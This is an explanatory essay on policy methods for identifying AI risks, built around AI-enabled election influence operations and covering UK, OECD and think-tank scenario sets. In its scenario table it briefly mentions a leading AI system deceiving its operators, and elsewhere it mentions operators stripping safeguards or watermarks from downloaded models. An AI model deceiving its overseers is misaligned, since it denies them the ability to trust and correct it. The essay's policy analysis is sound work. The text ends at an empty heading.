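# Scenario analysis, case studies and risk analysis as policy methods for identifying risks from new AI systems

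## What the three methods are and what information integrity means

Scenario analysis, case studies and risk analysis are families of methods that governments, research institutes and AI companies use to work out how a new AI system could cause harm. Scenario analysts write structured accounts of plausible futures and test plans against them. Case researchers study one real event in detail to learn how it happened. Risk analysts trace the steps from a source of danger to a harm, then estimate how likely and how bad the harm would be. All three methods predate these systems by decades.

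Those systems are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write articles and posts, translate, and carry out longer tasks. One policy question shows what each method can do with them: could a new language model make an election-time influence operation more damaging, and how would a policy analyst find out before it happens? Finding out beforehand is hard because the analyst has only a model that few people have used and some record of what earlier operations did with earlier tools. Investigators can recover accounts, posts and payments after an election.

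### Information integrity

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to shape the opinions of a target audience. A typical one might use several hundred accounts that pose as local voters but are all run from one office in another country. Such operations damage what is now called information integrity. Computer-security researchers coined the term in the late twentieth century for the accuracy, consistency and reliability of data inside a closed system, such as a company database, and diplomats later extended it to cover whole societies.

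The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Information Integrity* (2024) is an agreement among the mostly wealthy democracies of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. It defines information integrity as the result of an environment that "promotes access to accurate, reliable, evidence-based, and plural information sources" and in which people encounter diverse ideas, make informed choices and can better exercise their rights. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US standards agency, puts more emphasis on traceability. Readers can trace high-integrity information to its original source, verify it, and distinguish fact from opinion or inference.

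Official bodies define information integrity differently. Yadav, Wanless and Lai (2026), in *Multilateral Efforts on Information Integrity*, compared eight international initiatives and found definitions in six. They criticised several, including an earlier OECD wording, for mixing the qualities of information, such as accuracy, with the good results it should produce, such as better choices. The distinction matters in practice because an analyst can check whether a post is accurate and where it came from, but needs a much longer argument to show that voters exercised their rights less well because of it. The workable core of these definitions is a condition in which people can get accurate, traceable information and tell it from false or manipulated content.

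The OECD distinguishes disinformation from misinformation by intent. People who create or share disinformation know that it is false or misleading and mean to deceive or do harm, while people who pass on misinformation don't know that it is false or misleading. A language model can produce either. A chatbot spreads misinformation when it confidently invents a voter-registration deadline, but if a foreign agency uses it to write a thousand posts with a deadline the agency knows is wrong, the posts are disinformation. The OECD report *Facts not Fakes* notes that people who sincerely believe a deceptive story share it without malice, so an analyst cannot tell from the text alone whether someone is spreading disinformation or misinformation.

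*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a review of research from 2019 to 2024, includes the authenticity of speakers in information integrity, along with factual accuracy, sourcing and resistance to misleading framing. For example, two thousand fake accounts posing as pensioners deceive readers about who is speaking and how many people agree, even if the crime figures they post are accurate. The United Nations' *Global Principles for Information Integrity* (2024) lists elections among the moments when risks to information integrity are most pronounced.

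### Risk and uncertainty

Risk analysts still use a definition from the nuclear industry. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined a risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Written out, the answer is a set of triplets,

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

where $s_i$ describes a scenario, $p_i$ is its probability and $x_i$ measures the damage. For the election question, one row of the list might describe a foreign agency that uses the new model to run 5,000 fake accounts in the last fortnight of a campaign, followed by a probability and by an estimate of how many voters would believe a false claim about where to vote.

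Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common shorthand for risk, "probability times consequence". Suppose that one operation has an even chance of misleading 1,000 voters and another has one chance in a thousand of misleading 500,000. The product is 500 voters in both cases, but an election authority would prepare for them differently because the first is a likely nuisance and the second could overturn a close national result. Kaplan and Garrick therefore kept the whole list and drew it as a curve that gives the probability of damage at or above each level.

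They also separated risk from hazard, which is only a source of possible harm. In their example, the ocean is a hazard, and crossing it carries great risk in a rowboat but little in a liner. A model that writes persuasive posts in forty languages is a hazard. The risk also depends on who wants to use it, whether anyone reads the posts, and whether platforms catch the accounts posting them.

The middle question, about likelihood, is difficult because some uncertainty can't be measured. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and kept "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. For example, an insurer with fifty years of fire records faces risk, while a firm launching a product with no precedent faces uncertainty.

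Kaplan and Garrick avoided this problem by treating a probability as a degree of belief and reserving the word "frequency" for counts of events. On their view, probability is meant for exactly those cases where data is thin. A follower of Knight would reply that a number with no frequencies behind it isn't a measurement, even though it looks like one. For election operations, the disagreement is partly a matter of degree. Analysts know of enough past operations to make a sensible estimate of whether somebody will try one with a new model, but they have very little from which to estimate the chance that it changes who wins.

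### The steps of risk management

Standards bodies divide risk management into a sequence of steps, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sets out from the international standard ISO 31000 and related standards. An organisation first sets the scope of the exercise and the criteria for an acceptable risk. In risk identification, it finds the risks and describes their sources, the events that could follow, and the consequences. In risk analysis, it estimates how likely and how severe each risk is. In risk evaluation, it compares these estimates with the criteria, and in mitigation it reduces the risks it finds unacceptable. The order matters because an organisation won't estimate the likelihood of a risk it failed to identify.

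Evaluation works best when there is a number to compare the risk against. For instance, American aviation regulators want failures that would prevent a safe landing to happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. There is no such agreed figure for misled voters. AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model performance at which they promise extra safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability is only a proxy for risk, because a threshold describes the hazard but leaves out the people who might misuse the model and the obstacles in their way.

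### What each method takes in and gives back

Herman Kahn brought scenarios into strategic planning at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, where he wrote out ways a nuclear war might begin. The oil company Shell adopted the technique around 1970 to prepare for shifts in the oil market. Scenario writers start from trends and from critical uncertainties, which are very important factors whose course is highly uncertain, such as whether the best AI models stay on company servers or circulate as free downloads. They can extrapolate for the near future, but further out they have to invent credible developments. They produce a small set of contrasting stories, each longer and more detailed than a single row in Kaplan and Garrick's list. Several governments have written such sets for AI. A scenario can support the claim that something could happen and that an existing plan would fail at a particular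 point, but not a claim about how likely that is. Readers easily mistake a vivid story for a likely one.

Case studies come from social science, where sociologists, anthropologists and political scientists used them to explain single communities, decisions and revolutions in depth. To study an influence operation, researchers use account data, leaked documents, payment records, interviews and AI companies' threat reports to reconstruct who did what, with which tools, and how far the content spread. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of operation is possible, and it often shows which steps were hard or easy for the operators. It does not show how common such operations are. Investigators can only write up the operations they catch, and clumsy ones are presumably easier to catch.

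Structured risk analysis developed in nuclear safety. The landmark work was the Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975. It traced chains of component failures that could end in an accident, estimated how often each would occur, and compared the expected deaths with those from air crashes and dam failures. The inputs are a description of the system, failure data, and expert judgement where data are lacking. The output may be a register of risks, a causal diagram, or a full numerical model. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, writing for the Hoover Institution in 2025, reserves the term "risk analysis" for numerical work and calls an analysis that describes risks in words such as "small" a qualitative assessment. Other writers use the term more loosely, and the ISO standards use it for a single step. Under any of these definitions, the analysis supports a conditional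 claim that if its steps and estimates are right, the risk is about a certain size and a particular link in the chain contributes most to it.

### Why new AI systems strain all three

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study complained that no list of accidents could ever be complete, and that the scenarios nobody had thought of were the ones to worry about. Kaplan and Garrick agreed and added a row to the list, $s_{N+1}$, labelled "other". They argued that one could estimate its probability with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in light of evidence. The evidence here is that nothing in the "other" row has happened in all the years of experience so far.

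For AI, that experience is short. In the simplest version of the calculation, the analyst starts by treating every possible frequency as equally plausible. After $n$ periods without the event, the probability that it occurs in the next period is then $1/(n+2)$. This is about 0.2 per cent after 500 reactor-years without the event, but 20 per cent after three national elections without it, which is too imprecise to guide anyone. Incident databases help less than their size suggests because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, many depend on voluntary reports and so favour events that drew public attention over those that were most likely or most severe.

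The speed at which models change makes this worse. Developers often assess a model before other firms have built it into products, but many harms appear only afterwards. Case studies can come too late, because the operators may well have moved on to a better model by the time researchers publish. The quiet elections in the calculation above were not repeated trials of one system either, because different models were in use during each one.

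Another difficulty is that generative AI has many uses, whereas a reactor has one purpose and engineers can list its pumps and valves. NIST says even the known risks of generative AI are hard to estimate, partly because its users, uses, inputs and outputs vary so widely. It adds that outsiders can see little of the training data.

Under Knight's uncertainty, the analyst can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that with frontier AI the analyst cannot even complete the list. The paper contrasts this with drug safety, where a regulator who worries that a new medicine damages the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does, and needs only to learn how often the medicine causes it. The paper also warns against the "Lucretius problem", the habit of assuming that every possible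 harm has already occurred. NIST's guidance could be criticized for this, since it deliberately covers only risks for which evidence already existed in 2024.

One proposal is to have one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate their probabilities and losses, in repeated rounds. In a partial precedent, the US terrorism-insurance programme has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday.

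Carpenter and colleagues have catastrophes in mind, such as engineered pathogens and failing power grids, and elections look like a milder case. Forgery, impersonation and floods of repetitive messages are old techniques, so much of the list of scenarios already exists. Analysts mostly lack a way to tell how a new model changes the probability of those scenarios and the damage they would cause. Some scenarios are surely missing too. A list from 2019 would probably not have included voters asking a chatbot which party to support.

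### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI had to answer a version of the election question in public on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2. This language model was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text and could write coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would withhold the full model over "malicious applications" and release a much smaller one. It feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). OpenAI kept to its schedule even after others had released bigger models, because it wanted to give the field a complete test case of staged release.

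In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, OpenAI had answered the question of what could go wrong. It gave no figures for likelihood or damage, so critics had little to dispute except the decision itself. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a post from the teaching group fast.ai, set out a case for releasing the model but took no position on whether OpenAI should have done so. It also agreed that a proper analysis of misuse needs people from several disciplines who know the history of related fields.

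Partway through GPT-2's staged release, MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI had found no attempts at malicious use and had seen helpful uses such as code completion and grammar correction. This is weak evidence that the model was safe, because OpenAI could have found the same if the model was dangerous but its misusers went undetected, or if the slow release had given people time to prepare defences. Other researchers told the magazine that successful replications had made withholding the model moot. Kaplan and Garrick had similarly argued that a decision not to build a reactor also needs a risk analysis, with the same gaps in its list of scenarios. For GPT-2, the scenarios for withholding the model had to include the chance that somebody else would build the same thing within months.

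## Government scenario sets for AI in 2030

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) advises UK ministers and civil servants on science and long-term change. In 2023 it wrote five scenarios of how AI might develop by 2030, and in June 2026 it published five new ones. Civil servants can test a draft policy against each scenario to find where it would fail. Neither set contains much about elections, so an analyst using them for the election question first needs to know how GO-Science chose its scenarios, to avoid reading too much into what a scenario contains or leaves out.

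### How 32 combinations became five scenarios

GO-Science had to work fast in 2023 because its results fed into the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted that November. It consulted over 70 experts from industry, universities and government. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the published version of this work, acknowledges that the team may have missed some evidence and perspectives because of the short timeline.

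The team began with 27 important and uncertain factors, such as whether models would learn to improve themselves, whether chips would run short, and how much people would misuse AI. It grouped these into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how much countries cooperate. It then gave each uncertainty two extreme outcomes for 2030. For access, the extremes are controlled, where a few large technology firms run the best models on their own servers, and open, where start-ups and open-source developers offer models that people can run themselves. Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties make $2^5 = 32$ combinations, which is too many to plan for.

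To reduce the number of combinations, GO-Science used morphological analysis, a technique for problems with many interacting factors that can't be quantified. The analyst takes outcomes two at a time and asks whether both could hold in the same world. If not, the analyst discards every combination that contains the pair. Five axes with two outcomes each give 40 pairs to check, and each pair appears in eight of the 32 combinations, so ruling out one pair can remove a quarter of the combinations.

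GO-Science's experts thought that high capability fitted best with controlled access. High capability here means an early form of artificial general intelligence, able to set its own goals and act without human input. They thought such a system would most likely come from firms that spent enormous sums on computing power and data and would then guard the result. Open access, they thought, fitted better with low capability, since open-source developers catch up when the leaders slow down. On this reasoning, an analyst could reasonably rule out combining high capability with open access.

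GO-Science kept this unlikely combination in one of its final scenarios, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which scores 5 out of 5 on both capability and access. To explain how both could be so high, the team described a chain of events in which conflict disrupts the supply of chips in 2025, open-source developers turn to designs that need less computing power, several well-known researchers leave the big firms to join them, and in the late 2020s they combine a number of narrow systems into highly capable agents. The test therefore removes a combination only if nobody can think of a story that connects its parts, so the result depends a good deal on who takes part.

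The consistency check left 13 combinations, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The five scenarios were chosen for contrast, so they are not a sample of likely futures, and a harm that appears in three of them does not necessarily have a 60 per cent chance of happening. Finally, the team wrote up each chosen combination as a full narrative, with events, economic conditions and questions for policymakers.

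### The 2026 update

GO-Science did not publish the 2023 set until April 2025. By then the scenarios were dated, because each narrative includes "turning points" set in 2025, such as a worldwide shortage of data-centre capacity. The delay also left outside critics with over a year less to find mistakes.

For *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), GO-Science kept the earlier method and most of the framework. It split job losses from general use to make a sixth critical uncertainty, moved constraints such as chips and data under capability, and renamed several headings. It rewrote all the evidence and all five narratives. "AI Disappoints" became "Slow Burn" and "AI Wild West" became "Open Frontier". GO-Science also added a new scenario, "Augmented Growth", to balance a set that had deliberately left out any largely favourable future.

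The assumptions in the 2023 set quickly went out of date. Its low extreme for capability was a system limited to "call and response", which answers a prompt and then waits for a human. Early agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, often got stuck in loops, but by 2026 agents were in ordinary use. GO-Science cites measurements by METR, a research group that estimates the length of software task a model can complete about half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. METR's test covers one kind of work, but AI had clearly passed the low extreme of 2023. In the new set, even the slowest trajectory has AI writing nearly all code by 2030.

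The 2023 team also misjudged access to AI models. It expected open-source developers to struggle for money and computing power, and thought a few large firms would probably stay ahead. The large firms did stay ahead, but GO-Science estimated in 2026 that a freely downloadable model matches the best closed one after about three months, and Chinese companies lead in releasing such models. For influence operations, this access matters more than which firm leads, because an operator who can download a model about three months behind the best doesn't need an account with the company that made the best one.

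The scores in the two sets are not comparable. GO-Science lowered the capability score of its open-access scenario from 3 in 2023 to 1 in 2026, even though the AI in the 2026 version is much more powerful. A score of 1 now means the slowest plausible progress from a 2026 starting point. The scores are also rough. Slow Burn scores 2 for access in an annex to the 2026 report but 3 in the narrative.

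### Where elections appear

The table gives the scores from the 2026 narratives, with the harms to information that GO-Science describes in each.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation | Harm to information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | False stories about major events; hostile states' agents talk to voters before elections |
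| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | AI-generated content causes international incidents |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | None described |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | None described |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | People depend heavily on AI advice; the leading system deceives its operators |

Slow Burn is the mildest of the five scenarios. Progress slows after 2028, few people lose their jobs, and defences generally keep pace with attacks, so it scores 4 out of 5 for security. However, it is the only scenario in which AI interferes with elections. Hostile states use large numbers of AI agents to hold persuasive conversations with voters online, and trust in both the information environment and the democratic process declines.

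Slow Burn can score high on security despite the election damage because the security axis covers four things: whether AI systems pursue the goals their operators intend, whether people can control them, whether people can understand their reasoning, and whether criminals and hostile states misuse them. Disinformation is only one part of the fourth. AI-enabled cyberattacks are common in Slow Burn, but AI also helps defenders find and fix software flaws and write new programs with far fewer of them, which probably keeps the overall score high. An official who prioritised the scenarios with the lowest security scores would start with Take-Off and Open Frontier and might never reach Slow Burn.

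Elections may also be at risk in the other four scenarios. GO-Science warns that each narrative concentrates on its most pressing issues and that a point raised in one may apply to all. Agents in every scenario have the capabilities behind the Slow Burn operation. Even in the slowest trajectory, they can keep up a persona and have a basic understanding of people. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, they hold consistent identities and understand people well enough to sustain working relationships. In Take-Off, they manage enduring social relationships, and many young people prefer AI companions to human friends. An agent that can keep a colleague's trust for months could presumably keep a voter's trust too.

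The scenarios differ more in defences than in capabilities. In Augmented Growth, defensive AI stops most large-scale threats and allied governments share safety standards, so a foreign operation might well do less damage. In Open Frontier, operators can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, and attacks generally advance faster than defences. Open Frontier is therefore more likely than Slow Burn to have the worst election of the five scenarios, although GO-Science doesn't mention an election in Open Frontier. In Transformation Economy, mass unemployment has made AI the decisive political issue, and a foreign operation could exploit public anger about job losses without inventing much.

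In its 2023 set, by contrast, GO-Science treated worsening disinformation as one of the more certain trends, present to some extent in the background of every scenario, and singled out elections as key events for trust in institutions. The most explicit narrative, AI Wild West, describes free language models producing large volumes of text that nobody can identify as machine-written, and both states and private groups cloning voices and faces for political interference. The older set is the better guide on this point, because readers should assume some disinformation whichever of its scenarios they read.

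### What the design gains and costs

GO-Science acknowledges that its six uncertainties do not explicitly focus on societal impacts. This keeps the set general enough for the health department and the defence ministry to use the same five scenarios, and it limits the number of combinations. But public trust never varies independently, so no scenario combines safe, useful AI with people who stop believing official information, or dangerous AI with voters who have learned to check what they read. GO-Science suggests that societal trust could be among the most important factors in whether people adopt AI. An election analyst would have to add trust as a seventh uncertainty and repeat the consistency check.

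The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the set for health and care. Its team assumed high capability, reasoning that advanced AI would exist and that the open question was how the UK would use it. It therefore kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, reinterpreted the remaining uncertainties for hospitals and care homes, and tested the results in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. This is sensible for health, but an elections team that did the same would lose Slow Burn, the only scenario in the set that describes election interference.

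GO-Science also declines to say how likely each scenario is. It argues that policymakers face deep uncertainty, in which they don't know even the range of possible outcomes and more data will not produce a probability. This is close to Knight's position. The benefit is that officials can't plan for the likeliest future and ignore the rest, and nobody has to defend a percentage with little behind it. The cost falls on whoever sets the budget. Suppose that one defence works only in Open Frontier and another only in Transformation Economy, and the money will pay for one of them. The scenarios give no reason to prefer either. The official will choose anyway, using a private guess about likelihood that nobody else gets to examine. (The UK government does publish likelihoods for some threats, in its national risk register.)

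The scenarios still imply some judgements about likelihood. GO-Science says in its key findings that it expects the frontier market to remain highly concentrated toward 2030, but in the Open Frontier scenario many companies and countries compete at the frontier. This suggests that GO-Science considers Open Frontier less likely than some of the other scenarios, and the report would have been more useful if it had stated this openly.

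The third choice was to leave out any response by the UK government. If the scenarios already contained, say, a law on political deepfakes, officials could not use them to find out whether such a law would help. Leaving policy out also lets every department test its ideas against the same baseline. This is unrealistic, and GO-Science conceded in the 2023 set that it is "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030. Its 2026 narratives do include actions by other governments, such as American control over the most advanced systems in Take-Off, so the UK seems oddly passive by comparison. The omission matters particularly for influence operations, because operators change their methods when a government acts. Anyone using the scenarios to test a new rule has to work out for themselves how operators would respond.

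### Testing a plan against the scenarios

Stress-testing, one of three kinds of exercise GO-Science recommends, has officials take a policy through all five scenarios and record where it works, where it fails and what they would have to change. For example, an election authority might plan to rely on AI companies to spot hostile operators and close their accounts. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market, so the authority has only two firms to persuade, although attackers can still use freely downloadable models about 18 months behind the best. In Open Frontier, the plan fails because the operators run a downloaded model on their own machines and have no account to close. In Slow Burn, downloadable models have narrowed the gap with closed ones, so determined operators can get round the plan. In Take-Off, the notable developers have stopped releasing downloadable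 models, but the best systems belong to a partnership between the US government and its leading firms, so the authority depends on the US government's goodwill. The plan looks fairly sound only in Augmented Growth.

The authority learns that its plan depends on an assumption about access, which it may never have written down. It can then look for measures that work in every scenario. For example, it might set up a single official source for polling dates and places and make sure voters know about it well before a campaign starts. This would help them whichever model a forger used.

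In backcasting, officials describe the future they want in 2030 and work back to the present, asking at each step what must already have happened. If the aim is that nearly every voter in 2030 can check a claim about where to vote, the authority might need a trial at local elections in 2029, funding in 2028 and a legal duty in 2027. Officials separate the steps that the UK controls from those it can only influence. Backcasting counters the habit of starting from the department's current work, but it reveals little about whether the plan would withstand an opponent, so the authority has to return to stress-testing to check that.

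The remaining exercise introduces a shock, which may be a policy that fails, a trend that stops or an unexpected event. The 2023 set includes some of these shocks, which it calls "wildcards". In one, a security breach at the leading AI firm lets anyone with enough skill and resources run its best models without restriction. For the election authority, that would suddenly turn Transformation Economy into something like Open Frontier, perhaps during a campaign.

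### Scenarios from the OECD and the Centre for Future Generations

Two other organisations have published scenario sets that a policymaker might use alongside the British one. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) varies only the capability of AI. In its four trajectories, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Hobbs and colleagues reviewed research, interviewed experts and extrapolated trends, then scored each trajectory on nine abilities, including language, problem solving and social interaction, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. The paper gives a historical parallel for each trajectory. Passenger aircraft got much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then stopped at about 500 knots, which shows that a technology can stall after decades of rapid gains. The cost of DNA sequencing fell at an increasing rate for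 twenty years, which shows that progress can also accelerate over a long period.

The OECD paper contains no scenarios of elections or disinformation, but its scores are relevant to both. AI reaches 4 for language and 3 for social interaction by 2030 whether progress slows or continues at its recent rapid pace. The two scenarios differ in problem solving, creativity, memory and other abilities. If an influence operation needs a model for its ability to converse, an election authority should prepare for much the same threat in either scenario. This supports the reading of Slow Burn above, where slow progress gave no protection.

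The stalled trajectory, the low end of the range, is harder to use because its figure for software task length was out of date when it was published. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025 and assumed that AI would level off at twice the task length it could then manage, which for software comes to about 4 hours in 2030. Their paper appeared in February 2026, and GO-Science gives a figure of 12 hours for that month. A government that used this trajectory as its cautious case would be testing its policies against AI that is, by this measure, less capable than what already exists.

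The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, took morphological analysis further than GO-Science did. It listed 25 parameters, kept the nine that seemed most independent of one another, and defined each as a yes-or-no question with a threshold. Nine such questions allow $2^9 = 512$ combinations of answers. Checking answers in pairs is practical at this size, because there are only 144 pairs. The team also checked some groups of three.

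One of its tests is almost purely logical. There is a "clear front-runner" if one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors, and a "narrow US lead" if the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. An American front-runner would be at least a year ahead of every Chinese rival, so the two answers cannot both be yes. They can both be yes if the front-runner is an international consortium, so the team ruled out the pair only where no multilateral safety agreement exists. Fixing these three of the nine answers removes 64 combinations. Read strictly, the definitions also allow both answers to be yes if the front-runner is Chinese, since the American developer would then be "less than a year ahead". The Centre assumed there would be no Chinese front-runner, which was reasonable in 2025.

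Other exclusions were matters of judgment. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It considered such futures plausible but less relevant to policymakers, and it wanted to keep the set small. Open models always lead to trouble in these scenarios because of that editorial decision, so the pattern is not evidence about open models.

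The team drafted about ten narratives, revised them with comments from 20 experts outside industry, and ended with five, most of which have alternative endings: the Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. It also defined large-scale misuse as an event that causes over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or a change of more than 3 per cent in election outcomes. Few scenario writers give any figure for electoral harm, and a stated figure can at least be debated. The 3 per cent threshold is high for close contests, where a shift of half a per cent can change the winner, and it leaves out an operation that changes no votes but convinces the losing side that the count was false. The same yes-or-no question also covers bioterrorism and cyberattacks, so a "yes" does not show whether any election was affected.

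None of the three organisations gives probabilities. Their scenario sets share contributors, so the agreement between them is not independent confirmation. Hamish Hobbs drafted the OECD paper, contributed to the Centre's scenarios and is among the outside experts whom GO-Science thanks for review or advice. GO-Science's descriptions of AI in 2030 also follow the OECD's closely, in places almost word for word.

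### One detailed story instead of five broad ones

A vague policy can pass the test of a broad set of scenarios. The AI Futures Project, an American research group, became known for *AI 2027*, a single detailed forecast of how AI might overtake human abilities. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that anyone who proposes a policy for very advanced AI should write one concrete story in which the policy makes the world better. The group believes many proposals fail this test because at some point the writer cannot say what happens next.

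The group found such a gap while writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. It realised that neither side could check whether the other was complying, because much of the technology for checking did not exist. It added a crash programme to build that technology earlier in the story, which changed what it would recommend today. The same question can expose a hidden assumption that some actor will ignore its own interests. The group asks at each moment in a story whether everybody has already done whatever serves them best. If somebody has not, the writer has to explain why.

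The method is easy to apply to elections. Suppose a minister proposes compulsory watermarks, hidden signals that mark text or images as machine-made. A scenario to test the proposal could involve a foreign agency that wants to discredit postal voting three weeks before polling day. The agency downloads a model, removes the watermark and starts posting. Platforms scan for watermarks and find them mostly on harmless posts by people who follow the rules. Some voters may trust the agency's posts more because they have no watermark. The proposal might still be worthwhile for other reasons, but the minister would need to explain what it would do about this agency.

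The standard objection comes from probability theory. Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, because for any two events

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \le P(A).$$

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a hostile state uses AI agents to talk to voters before an election in 2030. If that happens, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a market crash in 2028 has led AI firms to cut their safety budgets. The probability of both is 10 per cent. Many readers will still find the longer version more convincing, because the crash seems to explain how the operation got through. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The mistake grows as the story gets longer. A story of ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, has about an 11 per cent chance of coming true in full.

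The AI Futures Project accepts much of this. It notes that people judge events they can easily imagine as more likely, so writers may come to believe their own stories, and it considers anchoring on one story perhaps the biggest risk of the method. Readers of a narrative also can't tell which parts the writer is sure of, because writers don't give each event a probability, such as a 38 per cent chance that the government nationalises the industry. The group's remedies are footnotes that state confidence, outside reviewers, and several stories with different starting points.

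The group's better reply compares a story to the blueprint that a building firm submits with its bid. A good blueprint isn't enough to win the contract, but a firm that can't produce one shouldn't be bidding. A story used this way doesn't have to be probable as a whole. If a plan fails in a plausible story, the planner has found a weakness that will usually appear in many other stories with different details. The watermark proposal, for example, fails wherever operators can get a model without a watermark, whatever happens to the stock market in 2028. A plan's success in a story is much weaker evidence, because the writer may have chosen the one set of details in which the plan works.

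The objection also applies to the broad sets, because their written scenarios are specific. A cell in the grid of 32 combinations covers many possible futures, but the Slow Burn scenario that officials read includes a market correction in 2028, a narrowing American lead and populist parties campaigning against AI. That exact future has almost no chance of happening. GO-Science's scenarios are useful if each stands for a family of similar futures, but the reader has to work out which details the whole family shares.

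The two approaches fit together fairly well for the election question. An election authority could write out the last three weeks of a campaign day by day, set in Open Frontier because its plan failed in that scenario. It could then change one detail at a time to see which details the failure depends on. The writer would still decide what every participant does, including the foreign agency, and would probably make the agency less inventive than a real one. Crisis exercises address this by giving the roles to different people.

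## Crisis workshops and policy games on disinformation

In a crisis workshop, experts build a fictional emergency together, work out why it got worse and look for ways to stop it. In a policy game, players take official roles and decide what to do as an emergency unfolds. Both examine a single crisis in much more detail than the UK and OECD scenario sets do.

### From a crisis story to a systems map

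In September 2025 the British think tank Demos and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, brought together 30 experts from industry, academia and government. Seger (2026) reported the results the following January in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*. Epistemic security is a society's ability to produce trustworthy information and rely on it. The term is close in meaning to information integrity, but puts more emphasis on defence.

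The experts developed four crisis scenarios, none of them about an election. In the first, hostile states set off a run on British banks. In the second, a far-right group carries out a chemical attack, and deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) make a minority community appear responsible, leading to revenge attacks against it. In the third, a legal system breaks down because digital records are corrupted and nobody can verify evidence. In the fourth, a foreign technology power uses its control of digital infrastructure to cripple essential services.

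The participants then turned each story into a systems map, a diagram of who is involved in a crisis and how they affect one another. *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, a summary of an earlier project at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), includes a similar map. It shows adversaries in red, groups trying to contain the crisis in blue, the public and other affected groups in green, and possible interventions in yellow.

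The technique is easy to apply to the election question. Suppose on the evening before polling day a foreign agency spreads a false report that floods have closed forty polling stations. The analysts first place the actors on the map, with the agency in red, the election authority, councils, platforms and news outlets in blue, and voters in green. They then draw arrows for the flow of information, perhaps from the agency's fake accounts to neighbourhood chat groups, and then to a radio presenter who repeats the report on air. Next they look for points where accurate information doesn't get through. The council's press office may have closed for the night, so the presenter can't check the story. Finally they add interventions, such as a live official list of open polling stations that broadcasters and platforms can consult at any hour.

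A map like this makes side effects easier to see. If the authority broadcasts a denial, the broadcast also reaches voters who had never heard the rumour and may now wonder about it. For this reason, *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020), the full report of the Cambridge project, warns against treating threats as a "laundry list" with a separate fix for each. It recommends combining maps with red-teaming, where someone works through the scenario from the adversary's side. Here a red team might point out that the agency could fake the live list. A map doesn't measure anything, though. The arrow from the chat groups to the radio station shows that a presenter could pick up the rumour, but not how often presenters do.

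When the experts in the 2025 project added interventions to their maps, seven areas came up in all four crises: local and regional news, media literacy, proof of where content and data came from, cybersecurity, AI risk management, crisis protocols for online platforms, and government preparedness. Seger calls these the most efficient targets for strengthening the UK's information ecosystems.

The overlap between the four maps is weaker support for this than it seems. Some of the areas, such as better government preparedness, are so broad that they would come up in almost any crisis. Demos also held some of these views beforehand, having called in February of that year for a better-prepared government, new regulation and support for the domestic supply of news (Demos, 2025). The experts may have reached the same conclusions independently, but Demos helped to choose the experts and wrote up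 the results. Calling an area "efficient" also requires some estimate of costs and effects, which a systems map doesn't provide.

Crisis protocols for platforms are among the more concrete proposals. In *New UK Prime Minister Should Elevate Defending Democracy Taskforce to Tackle Bots*, Perry (2026) argued that the communications regulator Ofcom should enforce such protocols instead of letting platforms choose whether to opt in. An election authority could test this proposal on its own map. For example, a duty on platforms to check claims about polling stations against the official list within an hour would act on one arrow on the map, and a red team could look for ways around it.

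### The bank run, step by step

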